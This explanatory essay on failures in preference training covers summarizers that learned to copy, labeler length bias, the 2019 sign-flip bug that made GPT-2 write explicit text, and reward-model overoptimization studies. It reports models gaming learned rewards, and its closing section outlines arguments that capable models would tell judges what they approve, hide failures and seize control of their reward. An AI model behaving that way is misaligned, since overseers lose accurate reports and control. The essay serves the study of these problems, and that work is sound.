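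Online collection also left little time to notice problems. Labels usually had to come back within about 30 minutes, and the team often discovered a drop in label quality only after a training run had ended. Scale's test questions also became less useful. They came from the original GPT-2, so at first they looked just like the real comparisons. Once the policy had changed, labelers could tell them apart because the real comparisons were full of copied sentences, which the test questions rarely contained.

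The researchers regularly judged summaries themselves during the project, but they were uneasy about publishing their own ratings as results. The accuracy counts are the only such ratings in the paper. ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts words and phrases shared with the reference, also disagreed with the labelers. It scored the copying model below the supervised one on both datasets. But it also gave lead-3 high scores, so it could not have reliably detected copying.

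Collecting all the labels in advance would not have been a good solution. Labelers preferred the model trained with online labels to one trained with 60,000 offline labels about 65% of the time on both datasets, and the offline model's summaries were often inaccurate.

### What the 2020 team changed

Stiennon and colleagues, who included several of the 2019 researchers, first acknowledged the mismatch between what labelers had rewarded and what the researchers wanted. They switched to collecting labels in batches, which gave them time to inspect each round before training a policy on it.

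OpenAI also worked with the labelers directly. It hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, so rushing no longer earned them more. During paid training, new labelers did some comparisons where they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room and sometimes discussed disagreements with researchers on video calls.

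The copying shortcut became harder to use when labelers had to write down what they understood from each summary before reading the post. A copied sentence that made sense only in its original context would be hard to understand at that stage. The instructions also became more specific, giving the most weight to whether a summary captured the essence of the post, followed by clarity and then accuracy.

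When comparing summaries from a supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2019, because labelers now chose between two summaries instead of four, which raised the agreement expected from random guessing from 25% to 50%. But in 2019, labelers' agreement with researchers was only about a third of the way from chance to the researchers' agreement with each other, and now it had reached that level. Labelers also agreed with researchers more often than with each other (69%), the reverse of the 2019 pattern on Reddit posts.

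The 77% applies only to that set. Across all the comparisons used to train the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time, ranging from about 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest comparisons to 85% for the best on the easiest. Much of the remaining disagreement came from the difficulty of the task. Researchers who had discussed a set of comparisons agreed with each other about 95% of the time.

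Preference training also no longer increased copying in the larger of the two models. The team measured copying by the share of word pairs in a summary that appeared in the same order in the post. In the larger model, which had 6.7 billion parameters, this share was 49% after supervised training and 46% after preference training. In the smaller model, it rose from 49% to 53%. Labelers no longer had much preference for copying either. When they compared two summaries by the larger preference-trained model, they chose the one with more copying 53% of the time.

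It is unclear how much of this improvement came from better labels. The 2020 policies started from a supervised model, which alone had reduced copying on Reddit posts from 71% to 6% in 2019. The models were also larger, and the team trained them only on Reddit posts, partly because copying already works so well on news. No experiment tested these changes separately. A policy could still overoptimize the frozen reward model between rounds of labels.

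### A preference for longer summaries

According to OpenAI, the new labelers tended to choose longer summaries, and the models learned to write summaries of the maximum length, 48 tokens. Favoring length may be reasonable, since a longer summary can cover more of the post and the instructions ranked brevity fifth out of six qualities, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Labelers preferred the larger model's summaries to the references 70% of the time, and this fell to 65% when the team controlled for length.

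The reward model exaggerated the preference for longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve existing summaries with small edits, then compared how often other people and the reward model chose the edited version over the original. When the edit made a summary longer, people and the larger reward model both chose the improved version 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people chose the improved version 76% of the time and the larger reward model only 63% (66% in the appendix).

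The labelers' preference for longer summaries and the reward model's exaggeration of that preference need different fixes. If the researchers want shorter summaries, they have to change the instructions or the length limit, because more labels of the same kind would only confirm the preference. The exaggeration is an error in the reward model. Longer summaries won slightly more often in the training comparisons, so the model could use length as a rough sign of quality even when an edit had removed useless words. Adding comparisons in which the shorter summary is better could correct this.

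Checking labelers against researchers would probably not have exposed the preference for length, because both groups favored longer summaries to a similar, small degree. In the comparisons that both groups judged, researchers chose the longer summary about 56% of the time and labelers about 54%.

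## How did a sign error produce sexually explicit text instead of gibberish?

In 2019, because of a bug, OpenAI trained a language model to write the kind of text that its reward model scored lowest. The KL penalty apparently kept the text readable. Ziegler and colleagues describe the incident in one paragraph near the end of the same paper that covers the copying summarizers.

The model was supposed to continue book passages in a positive, happy way. While reorganizing the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit continuations, however innocent the passage. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after the run had finished. They found the bug remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

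OpenAI's post announcing the work repeats the story in almost the same words. Neither account includes the faulty code, the value of $\beta$ or a sample of the output, so any explanation of the bug is partly a reconstruction.

### Which sign was wrong?

The published account seems inconsistent. Ziegler and colleagues would normally have expected a reversed reward to produce gibberish, but they add that the bug "also flipped the sign of the KL penalty." A reversed penalty would reward the policy for moving away from the reference policy, which should make the text less natural. Yet they also write that the model was "still regularizing towards natural language", so the penalty must have been working in its normal direction.

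The policy trains on $r - \beta\log(\pi/\rho)$, the reward model's score minus the KL penalty, and either term could have the wrong sign. The four invented continuations from the earlier explanation of the penalty show what happens in each case. The reference produces a neutral text 60% of the time (score 0), a happy one 39% of the time (score 1), an explicit one 1% of the time (score −3) and gibberish once in a trillion tries (mistakenly scored 5). With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy in each case is as follows.

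| Score | KL penalty | What the best policy mostly writes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Happy text (83%) |
| Flipped | Correct | Explicit text (86%) |
| Correct | Flipped | Gibberish (100%) |
| Flipped | Flipped | Gibberish (100%) |

When only the score's sign is flipped, each text's probability is proportional to its reference probability times $e^{-r/\beta}$. This factor is 1 for the neutral text, 0.14 for the happy one and 403 for the explicit one. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.60, 0.05 and 4.03, so the explicit text's probability rises from 1% to about 86%. The gibberish remains very unlikely because its reference probability is close to zero and its high score now lowers its probability further.

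When the penalty's sign is flipped, the policy receives a reward of $\beta$ for every nat of divergence. Always writing the gibberish gives a divergence of 27.6 nats, compared with 4.6 for always writing the explicit text. If the signs of both the reward and the penalty are flipped, with $\beta = 0.5$, the gibberish scores −5 + 0.5 × 27.6 = 8.8 and the explicit text scores 3 + 0.5 × 4.6 = 5.3. The best policy writes only gibberish, because no mixture of texts scores higher than the best single text.

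This last result depends on $\beta$. Below about 0.35, the explicit text would win even with both signs flipped, because the only gibberish in the example has an unusually high score. But a real policy can produce an enormous number of nonsense texts, many of them with low scores. At $\beta = 0.15$, the roughly 260 nats of a random 24-token continuation would also add 39 points, far more than the few reward-model points that normally separate good and bad texts. A flipped penalty should therefore have produced gibberish in the real task too.

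Only a flipped score with a working penalty fits what the researchers saw. The most likely reading of their account is that "the reward" means the whole quantity the policy trains on, including the penalty. Flipping all of it would indeed produce incoherent text. A second flip, of the penalty alone, would then put the penalty right again:

$$-\left(r + \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\rho}\right) = -r - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

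The penalty has the wrong sign inside the parentheses. The minus sign in front reverses both terms, so the penalty ends up correct but the score is negated. This is an inference from the wording and the outcome, since the researchers did not publish the formula that the faulty code computed.

### What the released code shows

OpenAI later released code for the offline version of the method, with a smaller model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, studied that code closely in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023). According to the study, the program calculates a KL term for every token and a single score for the whole text, then adds the score to the last token's KL term. With this design, one stray minus sign on the score would produce the explicit-text objective. That would be a simpler bug than two flips that cancel, but it does not fit the statement that the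 bug also flipped the penalty.

The released code probably does not contain the bug. Hugging Face's team ran it, and their own version closely matched its learning curves on the sentiment and descriptiveness tasks. A sign is easily lost even in their explanation, which defines the KL term as $\beta$ times the log-ratio and adds it to the score. A programmer who followed this literally would reward the policy for drifting.

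The controller that adjusts $\beta$ during training is unlikely to have caused the sign error, because it changes $\beta$ by at most 2% per update and so cannot make a positive $\beta$ negative. But if the penalty had been reversed, the controller would have made the drift worse, because each increase in $\beta$ would have raised the policy's reward for drifting further. The published sentiment runs had about 1,950 updates. Raising $\beta$ by 2% at each one would have multiplied it by more than $10^{16}$, and the text could hardly have stayed natural.

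### Why explicit text had the lowest score

Labelers had instructions to choose the most positive and happy continuation, but to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as "strongly negative" and not choose it "even if it expresses a positive attitude."

Ziegler and colleagues write that they instructed labelers to give sexually explicit text "very low ratings". But in the published procedure, labelers only picked the best of four texts. In an earlier version of the system, labelers rated texts from 1 to 10. The team dropped the ratings because good labelers used the scale differently and their scores drifted as the policy changed. If the bug occurred while that version was in use, the phrase "very low ratings" may be literal.

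Training a reward model on best-of-four choices can also give a text a very low score. Suppose an explicit text with a score of −3 appears beside three texts that each score 0. The model predicts that labelers will pick the explicit one 1.6% of the time. If they never pick it, even 1.6% is too high, and further training lowers its score again. A sad text's score doesn't fall as far, because labelers sometimes see it beside three sadder texts and pick it.

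The rule covered all offensive content, so it doesn't explain why the policy produced sexual text specifically. One possible reason is that the KL penalty favors text the reference model is already likely to produce. If an explicit text and a racist one have the same low score, and the reference model produces the explicit one ten times as often, the best policy does too. The reference model was trained on BookCorpus, which includes a lot of fiction and probably contains more sex scenes than most other kinds of offensive text. One continuation that the paper published from the model before reinforcement learning mentions an "old-fashioned, sexy little dress".

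The optimal policy in the example gives other texts a 14% probability, while the real policy wrote only explicit ones. A smaller $\beta$ would explain the difference. At 0.15, the starting value in the released code, the best policy in the example writes something else about once in eight million tries. A policy that always writes the explicit text has a divergence of only 4.6 nats. This is below the 10-nat target in the published sentiment runs, so the controller would not have raised $\beta$ to prevent it.

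### A better reward model would have made it worse

The original judges would have rejected the explicit text, as their instructions required, and the reward model evidently gave it a low score. The fault was therefore in the code between the reward model and the policy.

It was not reward model exploitation either, because the policy did what the reversed objective asked for and its learned reward fell.

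For the same reason, improving the reward model would not have helped. The more clearly it distinguished explicit text from everything else, the more strongly the reversed objective favored explicit text. If a cruder reward model had given the explicit text −1 instead of −3, then with the flipped score and $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy would have written explicit text about 10% of the time instead of 86%.

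If the team was collecting labels online, new labels would also have made the output worse. Once all four options were explicit, labelers could only pick the least offensive. The reward model would then have learned which explicit texts people disliked most, and the flipped score would have pushed the policy toward those.

### A cord for the labelers

Ziegler and colleagues suggested a safeguard modeled on Toyota's "Andon cord," which workers can pull to stop the assembly line when they see a problem. The safeguard would have let any labeler stop the training run while the researchers slept.

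The suggestion makes sense only if labelers saw the policy's output as it trained, which implies online data collection, although the paper does not specify whether the faulty run used it. The labelers had no obvious way to report a problem, because the labeling company's software returned only the number of the chosen text. A labeler who saw four explicit continuations of a harmless passage still had to choose one.

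Such a labeler would have had good reason to pull a cord. If the reference model writes explicit text 1% of the time and the four texts in a comparison are independent, all four will be explicit once in 100 million comparisons. With a policy that writes explicit text 86% of the time, all four will be explicit in 55% of comparisons. Real continuations are not independent, since they share a passage that may already be heading toward a sex scene. But two or three comparisons in which an innocent passage led to four explicit texts would still be convincing evidence of a problem.

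A cord that lets labelers stop training helps only with problems they can see and recognize. It would not have stopped the summarizers from copying, because labelers preferred copied sentences, and the people who judged the robot's false grasp would have had no reason to pull it. It would also be of little use in the batched collection that the team later adopted, because labelers there see a policy's output only after its training run has ended.

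Some automatic checks could also have caught this bug. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, a lecture on reinforcement learning from human feedback, people who train these models watch the KL divergence because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. But the KL penalty was working in the faulty run, so the divergence would probably have looked normal.

The reward model's score would have been more informative. Because it averages zero on the reference model's texts, a negative average means that the policy has become worse than its starting point by the reward model's measure. But the program has to record the score before the faulty line flips it, or training will seem to be going well.

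In online runs, the team also tracked how often labelers preferred the current policy's texts to the original model's. This figure would have fallen toward zero. A rule that stopped training when it stayed below 50% would have required no extra work. An even simpler safeguard is to give the training code a cheerful text and an explicit one before the run and check that the cheerful one gets the higher reward.

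The best-known retelling is a video whose script appears in *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd* (Writer, 2024). The script reconstructs the signs in the same way, with the penalty flipped twice. But it opens with one researcher who "made a typo", whereas the paper mentions only a refactor and does not identify who did it. The script also describes labelers giving the text lower and lower ratings as it became more explicit. This is plausible if the labels were collected online, but Ziegler and colleagues do not report it. Training had already ended when the researchers found the problem, so nobody shut down a runaway model.

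### Would a sign error matter in a more powerful system?

Two years before OpenAI described the bug, the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warned about this kind of mistake in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. His *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017) discusses outcomes worse than human extinction. He argued that most badly chosen goals would lead a powerful system to kill everyone, but that to cause something worse, it would need to identify what people most want to avoid. A system with a complete description of human values contains that information, so a single flipped sign could turn it from the best possible system into the worst.

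Yudkowsky considered adding a decoy to the system's goals, such as a rule that the worst possible event is for a certain meaningless code to appear on a piece of paper. If the sign flipped, the system would fill the universe with those pieces of paper instead of torturing people. He rejected this version because a system able to design its own successor would leave the rule out of it, since the paper matters only because of the rule. A decoy event that would happen occasionally anyway might avoid this problem, but the rule would need careful weighting, or the system would neglect everything else to prevent the event.

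His preferred solution was to leave the worst outcomes out of the system's goals. An early AGI would do limited tasks and avoid side effects its operators had not approved. If it learned from human labels, people would give the same "bad" label to everything as bad as death or worse, so the labels would not single out the worst cases.

In the example with four continuations, scoring the explicit text −1 instead of −3 reduces its share after a sign error from 86% to 10%. When the code is correct, the same change raises its share from 0.0007% to 0.04%, because the penalty for producing it is smaller. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how likely a sign error is and how bad the worst outcome would be.

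A sign error would probably not lead to disaster. It's an unusually obvious bug, because the system does the opposite of what its developers want from the start of training. A system learning from scratch will do badly long before it can hide the problem or resist being switched off. Most sign errors stop a system from learning anything useful. The worst outcome requires everything except the sign to work, including an accurate account of what people value. In 2019, anyone who read a few samples would have seen that something was wrong.

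Nobody on the team read the model's samples until the 2019 run was over. Training on expensive hardware often continues overnight, and a project with tests and careful programmers can still miss a bug. GPT-2 could already write fluent English before the faulty run began, so the reversed reward only had to change what it wrote about. The argument that a system with a reversed goal will be too incompetent to do harm is weaker when the system's abilities come from earlier training. It is weaker still if somebody reverses a setting after the system is in use, for example by changing the meaning of a value in a database without updating every program that reads it.

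The incident is evidence that a flipped sign can produce fluent text that looks deliberately bad instead of nonsense. It is much weaker evidence that such an error would go unnoticed in a dangerous system, since this one was easy to recognize and its developers found it as soon as they looked. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a system could do serious harm before anyone checked its output.

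A similar reversal can also be intentional. In 2022, a company that makes machine learning software for drug discovery reported an experiment with its software, which normally rewarded molecules for biological activity and penalized them for toxicity. The researchers kept the reward for activity but changed the penalty for toxicity into a reward. Within six hours, the software had proposed one of the most potent known chemical warfare agents, along with many other molecules that it predicted would be even deadlier. As in the 2019 incident, one part of the objective changed sign while another continued to work normally. A test for accidental sign errors would not have prevented this, because the researchers made the change on purpose.

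## What happened in 2020 when summaries were optimized too far?

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues deliberately over-optimized summarizers against a reward model to find out how far they could go before its scores became useless. The summarizers' predicted scores kept rising while people liked their summaries less and less.

Their ordinary models worked well. The team collected 64,832 human comparisons of Reddit summaries and trained policies with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, using a KL penalty with β = 0.05. Labelers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times the policy's size. When labelers rated each summary individually, they gave the top overall score to 45% of the larger policy's summaries and 23% of the references.

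### Weakening the penalty

For the stress test, the researchers used an earlier reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 47,000 comparisons. They trained several policies against it with different values of β, where a smaller β means stronger optimization. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries, and the researchers plotted the results against the preference the reward model predicted.

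Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the reward model's predicted preference kept rising, but the labelers' actual preference fell further below it. Eventually the reward model became anti-correlated with human preferences, so among the most heavily optimized policies, people tended to prefer the ones with lower scores.

One of these policies reached a KL divergence of 250 nats, and the paper prints eight of its summaries beside the reference summaries. In one reference, the writer is 28, lives in San Jose and wants to learn gymnastics. The policy's version begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". All eight of the policy's summaries contain three question marks followed by "negatively effecting", the misspelling "thoght wise", the word "dumbass", and "pls" near the end. Six mention an attempted compromise that appears in none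 of the references.

Stiennon and colleagues describe the samples as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but say they still give the rough gist of the post. The summary of a complaint about a broken fridge, for example, still mentions the landlord and the repair. The policy had apparently learned a template and filled in the subject of each post, whereas the unpenalized sentiment policy of 2019 produced the same words for every published prompt.

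The labelers rejected what the reward model scored highly, so this was a reward model error.

### Where the high scores came from

The team did not analyze what the reward model had rewarded in these summaries, but another of its tests suggests a possible explanation. About two thirds of the posts came from forums about relationships, where people often ask for advice. The team also told labelers to consider whether a summary served the same purpose as the post, so a request for help would often have been a sign of a good summary.

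The researchers took reference summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the added question higher 66% of the time, while the larger one did so only about 25% of the time. The earlier reward model may well have had the same weakness. Several of the samples end with "pls halp", which looks like an exaggerated request for advice.

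An invented example shows how a small weakness like this can produce the whole curve. Suppose urgent phrases improve a summary up to a point, so that a summary with $k$ of them has true quality $k - k^2/8$. The labelers have only seen summaries with zero, one or two urgent phrases, and over that range a reward model that gives 0.75 points per phrase is nearly right.

| Urgent phrases | True quality | Learned reward |
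|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 6 |
| 12 | −6 | 9 |

The reward model is off by at most 0.13 on the kinds of summaries that labelers compared. A policy that moves a little beyond them still improves, because adding phrases helps up to four. Each phrase after the fourth raises the reward but lowers the quality. At that point the policy is selecting for the reward model's error, much as the Atari agents did with their near misses, and a weak penalty is too small to stop it.

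The stress test went far beyond the summaries the labelers had compared. The earlier reward model was trained on summaries from people, supervised models and some mildly optimized policies, each within 3.2 nats of its own starting model.

### How far is 250 nats?

Best-of-N sampling gives a sense of how much optimization is involved. The supervised model generates N summaries of a post, and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. This optimizes the output without further training, and its KL divergence from the supervised model has a simple formula.

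Let $u$ be the share of the model's summaries that score below a given one. For a single random summary, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N is $N u^{N-1}$ times as likely as a single draw to land at $u$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the summaries that best-of-N picks. The average of $\log u$ over those summaries is $-1/N$, so (assuming no ties)

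$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N + (N-1)\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

With N = 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. The next table compares several values of N with the policies the team trained by reinforcement learning.

| Method | Setting | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N = 8 | 1.2 |
| Best-of-N | N = 64 | 3.2 |
| Best-of-N | N = 2,048 | 6.6 |
| Trained against the earlier reward model | β = 0.10 | 3.8 |
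| Trained against the earlier reward model | β = 0.07 | 9.4 |
| Trained against the earlier reward model | β = 0.05 | 19.0 |
| Main 1.3-billion-parameter policy | β = 0.05 | 18.0 |
| Main 6.7-billion-parameter policy | β = 0.05 | 14.0 |
| Policy that wrote the published bad samples | – | 250 |

Reaching 250 nats with best-of-N would take about $10^{109}$ summaries per post. Summaries were limited to 48 tokens, so 250 nats is at least 5.2 nats per token. Taking the geometric mean, each token was about 180 times as likely under the overoptimized policy as under the supervised model.

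Stiennon and colleagues found, however, that reinforcement learning had a higher KL divergence from the supervised model than best-of-N did at the same average reward, though the summaries were of similar quality. Some of the 250 nats probably came from changes that did not affect the reward.

The main policies stayed much closer to the supervised model, and their final reward model had better coverage. After training the three policies at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, the team sent the policies' summaries to labelers. About 12,000 of the roughly 17,600 new comparisons included at least one of these summaries. The final reward model had therefore trained on summaries about as far from the supervised model as the ones it scored during the main runs.

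The stress test was one experiment on one task, with a small, early reward model. It shows that overoptimization can happen when human labelers judge the summaries, but it can't show where the peak would be for another task or a better reward model. The main policies' success also doesn't prove that they stopped exactly at their peak, since a policy slightly past it could still beat the reference summaries.

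### ROUGE failed sooner

The team also used best-of-N to test ROUGE, a fixed word-overlap formula that uses no human labels. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from the smaller supervised model and picked the best separately by ROUGE, each of the two final reward models, and an earlier reward model. Labelers then judged the selected summaries.

Optimizing ROUGE reached its best result at a smaller N than optimizing any of the reward models, and that result was substantially worse than the best from the reward models. Learned rewards are therefore not unusually fragile. A summary can share many words with the reference and still be confusing or wrong, and a search through thousands of summaries will find some that are.

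ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the larger supervised model, but on only 50%, no better than chance, when both came from the larger trained policy. The larger reward model's agreement with labelers fell from 70% to 62%. Part of this drop probably came from harder comparisons, because labelers' agreement with each other also fell, from 71% to about 60%.

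### Replacing the labelers with a model

Measuring the curve precisely would have taken an enormous number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train language models to follow instructions. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one.

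The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized policies against each proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and measured the true result with the gold judge.

The outcome can be erratic for a single question. The paper follows one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", as N increases, using a proxy with 12 million parameters.

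| N | Subject of the chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy model stops picking the right answer once it has enough others to choose from. But the gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge, which few people would do. It is called "gold" only because the experiment treats its scores as the truth.

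### Two curves

Averaged over many questions, the gold score rises smoothly and then falls. Gao and colleagues measure distance as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and describe the gain in gold score over the initial policy as

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) A larger $a$ means faster improvement at the start, and a larger $b$ means an earlier and steeper decline.

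For best-of-N, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$, where the slope is zero, and is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and is gone at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning therefore takes more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve a policy and to make it worse, as Stiennon and colleagues had found. The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak.

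The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. It implies an infinitely steep improvement at the start, which can't be right. The researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried fit or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra constant.

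Gao and colleagues connect the two constants to two kinds of error. In the simplest case, the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise, and both have a normal distribution with a mean of zero. If an answer has a proxy score of $c$, its expected gold score is

$$c \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the gold score, an answer with a proxy score of $c$ has an average gold score of $0.8c$. An answer with a proxy score of 5 then has an average gold score of 4, which is still higher than the 3.2 for an answer with a proxy score of 4. Noise of this kind makes the average gain smaller than predicted but never turns it into a loss.

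The decline occurs only if some errors get worse as the policy moves away from the proxy's training data, as in the example with urgent phrases. Gao and colleagues use answer length as their example. They think such errors account for most of $b$, while ordinary noise reduces $a$. This is their interpretation of the fitted curves, and they did not measure the two kinds of error separately.

### What moved the peak

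Larger proxies withstood optimization better. In the reinforcement learning runs, $a$ stayed about the same for every proxy size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The peak's position depends exponentially on $a/b$, so even a modest reduction in $b$ can move it a lot. If $a/b$ is 2, the peak is at 7.4 nats, and reducing $b$ by 20% moves it to 20 nats.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not improve it.

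The researchers compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that size made less difference than they had expected. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Gao and colleagues trained policies with several KL penalty strengths and found that penalized and unpenalized policies had the same gold score at a given KL divergence. The penalized policies had higher proxy scores, so the gap between the two scores was wider. The penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping training early, and the team set it to zero in all its other experiments.

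The penalty can still be useful. Without it, the KL divergence kept growing during training, whereas a strong penalty made it level off. A project that cannot test its policy with people every few hours may find a strong penalty easier to use than choosing when to stop. Gao and colleagues also warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their learning algorithm already limited how much the policy could change in each update, which slowed its drift from the starting model. They could not explain why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

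The fitted curve also gives an estimate of how much fresh labels would raise the gold score. If a team divides the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model before each one, the final gold score is higher by $b\,d\log k$, assuming the constants stay the same and the distances add up. Two stages would add $0.69\,bd$ and four would add $1.39\,bd$, so each doubling adds the same amount. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, presents these diminishing returns as a result of the 2022 analysis, but its summary does not mention that Gao and colleagues derived them from untested assumptions and left the experiment to future work.

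The synthetic judge can reveal errors in the proxy, but its preferences are correct by definition, so the experiment cannot capture evaluator error, no matter how much data is collected. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the robot that only appeared to grasp an object. The synthetic judge and the proxies were also similar networks, so they may have shared errors that a human judge would have noticed.

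### Later tests of the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fit the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$, the same shape as the best-of-N formula, fit about equally well, so the study supports the general pattern more strongly than the exact formula.

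A further experiment tested whether summary length alone caused the overoptimization. Correcting the training objective for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality, but did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

*RePO* (2025), a paper on another direct method, replaced the KL divergence in the formula with the average reward margin during training, which is the gap in reward between the preferred and rejected texts. The formula still fit GPT-4's judgments well. But its two adjustable constants let it fit many curves that rise and then fall, so this too is weak evidence for the particular formula.

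A more substantial revision concerns the number of comparisons, for which the 2022 study had found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on how much any policy can gain from $M$ comparisons when its KL divergence is at most $K$:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward across possible answers, and $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The theory assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed.

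The best of $N$ normally distributed rewards is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average, and picking it uses about $\log N$ nats, so $K$ nats can gain at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The number of comparisons also limits the gain. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. Nothing is known about the others, so even a perfect choice can do no better than the best of those $2pM$.

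The second limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. If every answer is relevant ($p = 1$), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, a curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57%. The data for that proxy therefore hardly distinguish between the first two, but the tests with the larger proxies and noise-free labels favored the square root.

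The theory limits how much optimization can improve the summaries, but it doesn't predict that they will eventually get worse. In the construction that comes close to the limit, the proxy gives each answer its expected true reward given the comparisons, so further optimization can't make the policy worse on average. Real reward models extrapolate less reliably. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studies the problem in robots that choose movements by sampling many candidates and scoring them with a learned reward. It lists several partial remedies from earlier work, including combining several reward models.

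Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL divergence of about $\log(pM)$, since a smaller one wastes labels and a larger one risks overoptimization. For the 47,000 comparisons behind Stiennon and colleagues' earlier reward model, this is at most 11 nats, far below the 250 of the stress test. The recommendation is only a rough guide, though. The main policies of 2020 reached KL divergences of 14 and 18 nats, above their recommended maximum of also about 11, and people still preferred their summaries. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies or use human labels, leaving both to future work.

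## What do these episodes prove about larger systems?

These episodes prove that preference training can go wrong in several ways, but not that larger systems will fail more often. Some researchers expect the problem to grow with capability, while others see a series of small faults that engineers found and repaired. The episodes may also have too little in common to support any single forecast.

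### A failure that grows with capability

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, described one version of the pessimistic view in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading someone, but poorly for goals that are hard to measure, such as helping that person find out what is true. Machine learning widens this gap, in his view, because it can try a huge number of strategies for reaching a measurable goal.

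Christiano expects people to cope "for a while" by improving their measures and banning particular abuses. Eventually, he expects the systems to become too complex for people to fix by reasoning, so people will rely on trial and error, which again optimizes for something measurable. In one of his examples, law enforcement aims to keep complaints low and make the public feel secure, and ends up suppressing complaints and hiding its failures.

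Ajeya Cotra made a related argument about human feedback in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). She imagines a company that trains a very capable model on human judgments of many kinds of tasks, with only basic precautions. The model understands how its training works and what its judges believe. When the judges are wrong, agreeing with them gets a higher reward than telling the truth, so training favors a model that works out what they will approve of. Cotra thinks this would do limited harm in a laboratory. But once many copies are doing research faster than people can follow, they may get the highest reward by seizing control of the reward.

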